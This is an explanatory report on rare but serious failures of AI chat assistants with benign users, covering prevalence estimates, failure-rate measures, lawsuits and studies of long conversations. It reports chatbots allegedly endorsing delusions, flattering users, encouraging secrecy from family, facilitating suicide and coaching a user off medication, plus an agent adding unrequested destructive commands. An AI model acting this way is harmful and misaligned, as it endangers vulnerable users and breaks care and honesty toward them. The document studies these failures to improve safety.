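# Rare but serious failures of language models with users who mean no harm

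## What is a harm with no attacker, and how common are the situations behind it?

A large language model is a program that can write because it has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People use them for programming and homework, and also to ask medical questions, talk through quarrels with a partner, or have company.

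An AI assistant can do serious harm even when nobody is attacking it, though public worry about safety has mostly concerned misuse, such as someone tricking a model into giving instructions for a weapon. A person with thoughts of suicide may get a reply that pushes them closer to an attempt, and a person who has begun to believe that the neighbours are spying on them may get enthusiastic agreement. Both are benign users, meaning they are not trying to make the model misbehave or to harm other people. People in crisis count as benign users even if what they ask for would hurt themselves. These failures make up a tiny share of all conversations, so tests easily miss them, but there are so many conversations that the failures still affect a lot of people.

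### How a reply comes about, and what developers test

A chat model writes its reply from its context, which is all the text it receives: the standing instructions of the company that runs the product (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and the latest message. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one fragment, with some randomness, adds it to the context and repeats until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. The user's face, tone of voice and medical history affect the reply only if somebody has put them into words.

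A model's training affects which replies it favours. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, outlines the process. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text, then adjust it, largely with human feedback. People compare replies, a second model learns which ones people prefer, and its score becomes the reward for training the first. Developers now add synthetic examples based on written rules, but human feedback remains central. Because people often like agreement in the moment, human feedback has a known side effect called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

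Before release, developers test the model and publish the results in a document called a system card. Every test needs a set of inputs and a grader, a person or another model that judges whether a reply counts as a failure. The score's meaning depends mostly on where the inputs came from.

Tests of adversarial robustness measure how well a model keeps to its rules when someone is deliberately trying to make it break them, so testers look for inputs that succeed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early automated version, in which one language model writes test messages, the model under test replies, and a classifier picks out the bad replies. Tests of ordinary use start from messages that resemble what people really send, in roughly the proportions in which they send them. A good score on one kind of test is a poor predictor of a good score on the other.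 A model may refuse every trick request its testers invent and still agree with a frightened user that the neighbours are probably listening.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes test conversations with people in distress, who are not attackers. OpenAI's staff chose these conversations because they were highly likely to draw out a bad reply, and the company warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

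### Failure on a harmless request

*Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls one class of these failures "secondary risks". A secondary risk occurs when the prompt is benign, the reply does the task, and the reply is harmful. Jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training, typically don't count because the prompt isn't benign. Hallucinations, or invented facts, don't count either, because the paper treats a wrong answer as a failure to do the task.

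They distinguish two forms. In an excessive response, the model completes the task and then adds something harmful. In their example, a user asks an AI agent how to clean up disk space, and the agent answers correctly but then adds risky deletion commands that could permanently destroy data. In speculative advice, the model guesses at an unstated wish and acts on the guess. For example, it recommends high-risk drug trials to a user who asks a neutral question about raising their income.

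The explanation starts from the fact that short requests leave a lot unsaid. Training then rewards each reply for doing the task and for seeming thorough, and subtracts a penalty based on an imperfect safety score. A further term keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If the safety score misses a harmful addition, the longer reply scores higher because it seems more thorough. Under this objective, the best policy gives reply r to prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(r | x) · exp(s(x, r) / β), where π₀ is the model before this training, s is the total score and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If one reply scores Δ higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(Δ / β).

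Chen and colleagues conclude that secondary risks occur with non-zero probability. That is a weak claim, because under this formula any reply that was possible before training stays possible afterwards. It is more useful to know that training makes the harmful addition more likely when the safety score doesn't detect it. Only experiments can show how much more likely, and Chen and colleagues did find such failures in a range of popular models.

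In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), working at Microsoft, arrived at a similar category by comparing the severity of prompts with that of their replies. People had labelled both on a four-step scale from safe to high. In one pattern, a benign prompt led to harmful detail nobody had asked for. In another, the reply stayed on topic but was more severe than the prompt. A single pass-or-fail score per reply captures neither pattern because it leaves out the severity of the prompt.

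The definition of secondary risks is a little too narrow for this report. If a model invents a dosage for a child and the parent believes it, the definition excludes the case as a hallucination, even though the parent attacked nobody and the child may suffer. In the broad sense, a harm with no attacker needs only conditions B and H.

### Four measures of failure

Let x be a context and P the distribution of contexts in actual use, meaning how often each one occurs. Let f(x) be the probability that a single reply by the model to x is a serious failure, which researchers call the elicitation probability of the failure. People may use "the failure rate" to mean any of four numbers.

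- The average failure rate is A = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P. It is the share of seriously bad replies over all expected use.
- The worst-group rate is W = max over g of E[f(x) | x in g], where g runs through a list of named groups of users or situations. Somebody has to write the list first, and a group that nobody thought of cannot raise W.
- The realistic worst case is R = max f(x) over all x in B*, where B* is the set of contexts that benign users could plausibly produce. It makes no difference how seldom they produce them.
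- The unrestricted worst case is U = max f(x) over every possible input, including strings of nonsense that only an attacker's software would find.

If the groups cover all conversations, A is at most W. If they contain only plausible contexts from benign users, W is at most R, and R is never more than U. So a developer who could bring U close to zero would bring the other three close to zero too. Short of that, an attack test only shows the highest f the testers found, and they usually searched contexts that benign users never produce. Two models can have the same U while R is high for one and low for the other.

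An average failure rate can hide a large increase in failures among a small group of users, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, 1,500 of them with a person in crisis, and it fails seriously in 0.1% of the ordinary conversations and 10% of the crisis ones. That makes about 999 failures in ordinary conversations and 150 in crisis ones, for an average of 0.115%. If a new version fails in 20% of the crisis conversations, 150 more people in crisis get a seriously bad reply, but the average rises only to 0.130%. If the new version also fails slightly less often in ordinary conversations, at 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the average falls to 0.110%, and the new version looks like an improvement.

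The 10% in this example can come about in two ways, which need different remedies. Every crisis conversation may carry a one-in-ten chance of a bad reply, in which case the failure is a rare output on inputs that usually go well. Or the model may fail every time in a tenth of crisis conversations, such as those in which the person never uses an explicit word, and never fail in the rest. The failure then belongs to a rare context, a realistic situation that makes up a very small share of all conversations. A and W are the same in both cases, but R is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second.

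A tester can sample many replies to the same context to see whether a bad reply is a rare output or whether the context always produces bad replies. If a second model checks each reply and rejects the bad ones, sampling again will usually fix a rare bad output. Resampling doesn't help when every reply to a context is bad, and someone has to discover that context before the problem can be fixed.

### How common the situations are

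The most cited figures are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show certain signs of trouble. ChatGPT has since grown from 800 million weekly users to over 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site that draws on Bloomberg. The last column below multiplies OpenAI's shares by 1.2 billion, assuming the shares have not changed.

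| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week at 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added together. In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

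To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for matches in real traffic. It calls the results initial and warns that they may change materially. The hardest problem is false alarms. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At a rate of 0.15%, a detector flags 1,500 people in a million. If it wrongly flagged one healthy person in a thousand, about 1,000 of those 1,500 would be mistakes. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate in its announcement. Detectors also miss some people in danger, who never write anything a detector would recognise.

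Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, and researchers were still relying on it a year later. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), on people with suicidal thoughts who turn to chatbots, cites the same 0.15%. The nearest independent check is *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. It found that an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of the conversations, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all.

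The larger figure, 4.90%, is uncertain. McBain and colleagues checked the classifier against human judgement on 370 conversations, and it wrongly flagged 5% of those that had nothing to do with mental health. If that rate held over the whole collection, false positives could account for nearly all of the 4.90%. The collection is also an unusual sample because, as epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) points out, it holds only conversations that users chose to make public. People probably share conversations about a crisis less often. The 0.21% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.15% either, because it counts conversations rather than users, and it counts requests for psychological help, most of which need not involve a crisis.

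Differences in definitions and units explain much of the disagreement elsewhere in this literature. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports that between 3% and 70% of AI users turn to it for mental health, and settled on 27% as their own approximation. That is a share of people, most of whom will also use the assistant for many other things, so it is consistent with mental health making up a very small share of conversations.

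In a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, Anthropic classed 2.9% as affective, meaning personal exchanges that people enter for emotional or psychological needs, such as counselling, companionship or relationship advice. Under 0.5% of the sample was companionship or roleplay. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* treats these figures as a sign that the phenomenon has been oversold. In a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations, summarised in University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, about 6% asked for personal advice. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27% of the advice conversations. The 2.9% and 6% figures measure different categories, so they do not show growth.

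### How often the model itself goes wrong

All of these figures describe P, the situations people bring. There is much less public evidence on f, the rate at which models fail in those situations. OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standard by about 65% in conversations on suicide and self-harm, but did not report the rate before or after. On a set of test conversations on the same subject, the updated model met the standard 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. The remaining 9% is not an estimate of f in real crisis conversations because, as OpenAI itself notes, the test conversations are deliberately hard. What counts as a failure is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases.

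Sharma and colleagues had models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A first pass removed purely technical conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results are close to a count of harms with no attacker. They found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential for distorting beliefs, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. If there were 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean roughly 76,000 and 300,000 such conversations.

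The breakdown by subject shows how a group's rate can differ from the average. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic, and fewer than 1% of those conversations were rated moderate or severe. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%.

These ratings measure the potential for harm, and a user may ignore a bad reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs in the text that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they treat as a lower bound because people who regret following the advice may never return to the chat to write about it. The severity ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. In over 95% of checked cases, the model's rating was within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. But moderate cases greatly outnumber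 severe ones, so a modest number of one-step errors could change the severe count a good deal. User ratings can't easily correct for this, because people gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-up than usual.

Pre-release tests contain few questions about suicide or self-harm. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the question sets that researchers use to test medical AI. Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 mentioned self-harm, together under 0.7% of the total. That share is not low compared with real traffic, but the absolute number is small, and few of the questions are in the right format. Of the 73 about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from forum posts and only nine from tests that imitate a conversation with a chatbot. A model that fails one time in ten has a 39% chance of passing all nine.

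### What incident collections add

For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues reviewed over 700 reported incidents and kept 68 harmful conversations with chatbots and similar text systems. By their count, flaws in the model caused 76% of the incidents, technical faults 9% and intentional abuse 15%, so about 85% involved no attacker.

The 85% covers only incidents in the collection, not all harm. To be included, an incident needed a published transcript and possible damage to the company that ran the system, usually embarrassment. A posted screenshot of a funny or offensive reply easily meets those conditions, but most private conversations that end badly do not. Misguidance of vulnerable people made up 5% of the hazards that Le Jeune and colleagues recorded. Because of how they had to select incidents, that figure could be far too low.

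Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found a very different split, attributing 198 of 499 incidents at least partly to malicious use. However, their collection covers images, audio and video as well as text, and most of the malicious cases they describe involve deepfakes, which harm a third party while the system does exactly what its user wants. Only 19 incidents involved a system that misbehaved because of adversarial prompting. For text systems, invented facts were a common cause. The collection also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, because in both source databases an incident is a single event. It includes one case of self-harm and five of loss of life.

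Both collections suggest that attacks on the model account for a minority of the reported problems. Neither can give a rate, because nobody knows the total number of conversations, and both depend on what reporters and users chose to publish. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, which collects press coverage of psychiatric crises, has the same limits. It covers people who reportedly became delusional, harmed themselves or died by suicide after using a chatbot, and some cases of this kind have led to lawsuits. It is hard to tell from a news story whether the chatbot caused the crisis or the person was already in crisis when they turned to it. The reported cases followed intensive conversations, which a test with one message and one reply cannot reproduce.

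## Why do safeguards weaken in long, emotional conversations?

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with homework and advice on getting into top universities. PolitiFact used court records and chat excerpts from his family to trace how he then began to confide in it. In March 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Adam died by suicide in April 2025.

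Adam's parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT made him dependent on it and took the place of his family and friends (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice and stop him, it urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and that it gave him information about methods and encouraged him.

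According to the complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and the weekly count rose from two or three in December 2024 to over 20 by April 2025. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. If these numbers are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger many times and the conversations continued.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility. It said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, which forbid using the product for suicide or self-harm. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Breaking the terms does not make a suicidal teenager an attacker, though it may matter a great deal in court.

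OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It accused the family of quoting selectively and filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account. Both sides may be right about what ChatGPT wrote, since it could have given those referrals and also written the messages that the family quotes.

### Where the lawsuits stand

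The Raine case is now one of twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The lawyers' motion covered eight of them, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five of those eight as wrongful death claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

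Courts still have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because US product liability law doesn't cover services and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service. They also have to decide whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's output, and whether Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a model writes. As far as public reporting shows, no court has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

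On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also works on the Raine case, announced three more lawsuits. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, filed the third lawsuit. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. For nearly three years, Mathias had occasionally asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras or hiking routes. In January 2026 he took up Stoic philosophy, and his parents allege that over three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They say he had no history of mental illness. If they can prove that,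 OpenAI will not be able to point to earlier risk factors, as it did in the Raine case.

On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death in February, alleging that ChatGPT coached her into giving up her medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

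In other cases a chatbot allegedly reinforced a delusion. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate's complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, agreed that his mother was spying on him and eventually convinced him that she was trying to kill him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

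In Hagens Berman's press release *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, which names the wrong state, lawyers for Soelberg's estate say he spent hundreds of hours over several months with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They say ChatGPT first confirmed his suspicions and later suggested new ones, and that when he asked for a clinical evaluation, it put his risk of delusion near zero. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate's suit to continue alongside a separate state suit on behalf of his mother's estate. The ruling was procedural and did not address what ChatGPT did.

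Lawsuits can't show how common such cases are, because only cases that ended badly reach a court. Millions of teenagers use ChatGPT for homework without coming to such harm. But the suits tend to describe a similar pattern, in which a user starts with ordinary tasks, begins to confide in the chatbot, and receives harmful replies after weeks or months of confiding.

### What OpenAI said about long conversations

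On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. Because OpenAI is describing its own product, this is an admission that the problem exists, but the company gave no figures to show how large it is.

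Wan's parents describe the same pattern with medical advice. When their daughter first asked about reducing her dose, ChatGPT recommended medical supervision. Later, they say, it drew up a plan that no doctor had approved. She was a very heavy user, with 10,761 messages in September 2025 alone, according to the complaint.

Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose a model has a one in 200 chance of replying harmfully to each message from a person in distress, independently each time and at any point in the conversation. The chance of at least one harmful reply after n replies is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% for ten replies and 78% for 300. Safeguards weaken when the elicitation probability f(x) is higher for a context x that contains a long history. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the failure rate per reply at different conversation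 lengths.

### Training on short exchanges

One proposed reason is that developers do most safety training on short exchanges. Training changes a model's replies most reliably in contexts that resemble the training examples, and 400 messages of intimate talk with a chatbot resemble few of them. What the model learned about crisis messages may therefore carry over only in part. OpenAI's statement fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because the company did not say how long its training conversations were.

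*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of the effect of conversation length. It draws on the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. The test uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours. Some of these are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user, and others are protective, such as discouraging self-harm.

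They then replayed each stretch to newer models. For each user message, the tested model received the real transcript up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 scored the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and the researchers used a cutoff to convert the score to yes or no. They then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next real message, so the tested model's replies never changed the conversation.

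The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour, for three of the behaviours and six of the 16 models tested. The last row covers the chatbots' original replies in the logs.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
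| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |

Models differ widely, and one that rarely shows one harmful behaviour may still do badly in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, seldom endorsed a delusion but almost never discouraged self-harm. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-5.4 did far better than both.

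The original replies look worst partly because Moore and colleagues chose stretches where the chatbot had shown the behaviour, which makes the original rates high. Even GPT-4o scored much lower when they reran it on the same messages. They suggest that part of the gap may come from features of the live product that a replay leaves out, such as its memory and system prompt. If so, the replays understate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

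To measure the effect of length, one study added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. This part of the study used GPT-5.4, which had done well on the short version of the test. With 350 added messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact numbers. The self-harm test has only 40 stretches of conversation, from six people. Fewer remain at 350 extra messages, because a stretch near the start of a conversation doesn't have that much history, so the two percentages come from slightly different sets of stretches. For this reason, the researchers repeated two of their other comparisons on a fixed set. The grader matched human judgement about 78% of the time. The test also counts every reply in a stretch, but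 a good listener would not discourage self-harm in every message, so some of the 30% may not be failures.

### Continuing its own earlier replies

A model's earlier replies are part of the context that shapes its next one. If the model has been affectionate and agreed that the user has a special mission, it will most likely continue to do so. One bad reply can therefore make another more likely. The model has no separate record of how it should behave that stays fixed as the transcript grows.

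Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of length with a regression:

P(behaviour) = α + β₁ · (N / 100) + β₂ · (p / 0.1)

Here N is the number of added messages, p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that already showed the behaviour, and β₁ is the change for every 100 added messages when p stays the same. β₁ was about 4 percentage points for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, about 6 for relationship behaviour, such as declaring love, and about −4 for discouraging harm. For sycophancy and for facilitating harm, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

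Moore and colleagues conclude that the earlier replies cannot explain the whole effect of length, but this follows only for earlier replies of the same kind. A history full of romantic replies might make a delusional reply more likely, and this would be counted in the regression as an effect of length. So would the influence of anything the user had written, and people in a delusional spiral write a lot. β₁ therefore measures the overall effect of a longer history, and weak training on long contexts can be only one part of that effect.

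Another clue comes from the reasoning that some models print before they answer. Moore and colleagues read examples from a larger Qwen model, and the reasoning frequently justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or roleplay. A long history makes that interpretation easier, since hundreds of messages in the same style look more like a shared story than like one person in trouble. The researchers examined only some examples from one model, so this is a possible explanation, and how often it applies has not been measured.

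The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the replay method. The tested model had to continue a conversation in which a different model, usually GPT-4o, had written the earlier replies. The tested model's own replies might never have led the conversation to that point. The situation isn't wholly artificial, though, because a company can replace the model partway through a user's conversation.

### Agreeing with the user

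Many of the lawsuits centre on sycophancy. It may do little damage in a single reply, but over a long conversation the user can build on each agreement, go a step further and get agreement again. OpenAI gave a milder example in its August 2025 statement, in which someone says they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have convinced them they are invincible. ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

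The zero effect on sycophancy in DelusionEval isn't evidence against this explanation, because the replay method couldn't have detected the process. The user couldn't react to the new model's agreement because their messages were fixed. A model can also be equally agreeable at message 10 and message 400 but do more harm at message 400, because by then it is agreeing with something much worse.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. It used 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion to create 30 fictional people. Each had a background, some vulnerabilities and one delusional belief, which concerned a sentient or godlike AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. A language model played each person for 16 turns, reacting to the chatbot's replies.

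Every conversation began casually, moved through mild and then moderate distress, and ended with four turns in which the person also spoke of harming themselves or others. The researchers compared three courses of distress: one spread the stages evenly, one stayed longer on mild distress, and one stayed longer on moderate distress. Each person went through the conversation twice, once with the delusion and once with the same distress but no delusion. This matching is the study's main strength, because a difference between the two versions comes mostly from the delusion.

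Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of turns and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made the weaker models less protective at the most dangerous stage. OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or other support at least once in 66% of the conversations about distress alone, but in only 22% of those with a delusion.

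When the researchers asked these models to rate the distress before replying, the models rated it moderate in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion, nearly as often as in those without one. They detected the danger but failed to act on it. The Raine complaint describes a similar failure, in which software flagged the messages and the conversation carried on.

Aquilina and colleagues then compared replies that validated the person's feelings with replies that accepted the premise, for example by treating the spiritual mission as real. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of replies that accepted the premise were associated with fewer suggestions of support (a correlation of −0.44). Without a delusion, the same runs were associated with slightly more (+0.26). Validating feelings was associated with a similar reduction in both versions. They suggest that each unchallenged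 premise makes it harder to step in later, and call this "narrative debt". This is a hypothesis, since a correlation can't show whether accepting the premise caused the failure to suggest support or whether weaker models are simply more likely to do both.

The three courses of distress made no difference to the average outcome. Serious failures also appeared within 16 turns, so they don't require months of conversation. The study provides little other evidence about the effect of length. It also leaves out persecutory delusions, which Soelberg allegedly had, and it's unclear whether its simulated people talk like real ones.

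Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies and did worse in the replays of real transcripts, where it endorsed a delusion in 11.9% of replies. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, and Moore and colleagues deliberately picked bad moments. Still, one would expect this gap if a model seldom starts agreeing with a delusion but continues more readily once the transcript contains agreement attributed to it.

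*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) looked for a gradual build-up in somewhat longer conversations of 34 turns, using old posts from Reddit, a large discussion site. One group was 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The comparison group came from communities on subjects such as cooking and physics, and was matched to the first group on writing style and level of activity.

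GPT-5-nano simulated each user by imitating the writing in five of that person's posts during a conversation with GPT-5 or one of two small open models. A classifier rated each turn from 0 (no delusion-related language) to 1.

In the first group the score rose by about 0.02 a turn with all three chatbots, or about 0.2 over ten turns. In the comparison group it fell slightly, at an average rate that the paper gives as −0.013 in one place and −0.018 in another. Language that questioned whether reality is real rose fastest. The chatbots often answered such remarks with statements that are true but sound like partial confirmation to someone who already doubts reality, such as that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories.

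This study is weaker evidence than the other two. The researchers trained the classifier on posts from the same communities that defined the groups, so a high score may partly mean that the conversation stayed on the subject. Several of the communities concern feelings of unreality, which a person can have without holding any false belief. Both speakers were language models, and the study did not test the simulated user with a neutral partner, so some of the rise could come from GPT-5-nano exaggerating the character it was given. Shimgekar and colleagues call the conversations stress tests and make no clinical claims.

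### Telling the model about the danger

If models recognise distress without acting on it, a reminder might help. Aquilina and colleagues tried seven kinds of reminder on the four open models. Some had the model first assess the user's distress or delusion, some had it write itself advice on how to reply, and some had it do both. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 0.5 means that a reminder halved the odds.

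Assessing distress cut the odds of enabling harm to 0.36 times their previous value in conversations without a delusion. When a delusion was present, this ratio was 2.69 times as high, at 0.97, so the benefit almost disappeared. The only reminder that significantly reduced agreement with the delusion itself required the model to assess whether the user was delusional and then write explicit guidance for its reply.

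That reminder depends on the model spotting the delusion, and the weaker models did this poorly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in which the user was only distressed. A reminder triggered by so many false alarms would make a chatbot treat many unhappy people as delusional. False alarms also affect estimates of how common such conversations are.

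Shimgekar and colleagues got a better result from a simpler warning. They added the user's latest delusion score to the chatbot's instructions and told it to respond accordingly. The scores then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn. Two people also judged whether delusion-related language decreased in 100 conversations, some with the warning and some without. Their judgments matched the presence or absence of the warning in 88% of cases. However, the warning came from a separate classifier trained on the same kinds of posts that the simulated users imitated. A real product would have to detect delusions in people it has no prior data on.

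### Harmless requests that depend on something said earlier

In all the failures so far, a model received the warning signs and replied badly. Other requests look harmless unless the model connects them with something the user wrote much earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. The Habib complaint alleges that on 30 March Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that 23 days later, on the night of his death, it helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after he died. A model that received only the scheduling request would have no sign that he was at risk.

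An early message can change the meaning of a request made hundreds of messages later. Training on crisis messages doesn't help the model recognize this if the early message isn't in its context, and if it is, the model still has to notice the connection. A test with one message and one reply can't measure whether the model retains the early message or makes the connection, because the reply looks fine on its own.

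*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier statements that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context so that it can refuse to give details, calm the situation or point to help when an earlier request makes a later one look different.

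The company reported the following improvements on its own tests, which it designed to be hard.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The first row measures the whole update, including the new training, so it doesn't show the effect of the summaries alone. The announcement gives no absolute rates, before or after, and doesn't make clear whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, which would still be alarming, or from 60% to 90%.

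The reported improvement implies that the older version of ChatGPT failed at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, about nine months after OpenAI first acknowledged the problem with long conversations. If the share of safe replies rose by half in relative terms, it was at most 66.7% before, because one and a half times any higher rate would exceed 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most 50%. These tests, like some of OpenAI's other tests, were deliberately hard, so the results don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in actual use.

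In over 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats a person in later conversations that may have nothing to do with a crisis. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

The experiments with reminders give some reason for caution about summaries. Aquilina and colleagues tried seven reminders, one of which had the model summarise the conversation before each reply. This cut the odds that the model would suggest support by 39%, and agreement with the delusion seemed to go up. The researchers think that the model was rehearsing the delusion by summarising it. OpenAI's notes are much narrower, and it trained ChatGPT to use them, so they may well avoid this. But a note that a user's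 mother is spying on him would do harm if the model took it as a fact about the mother rather than a record of what he believes.

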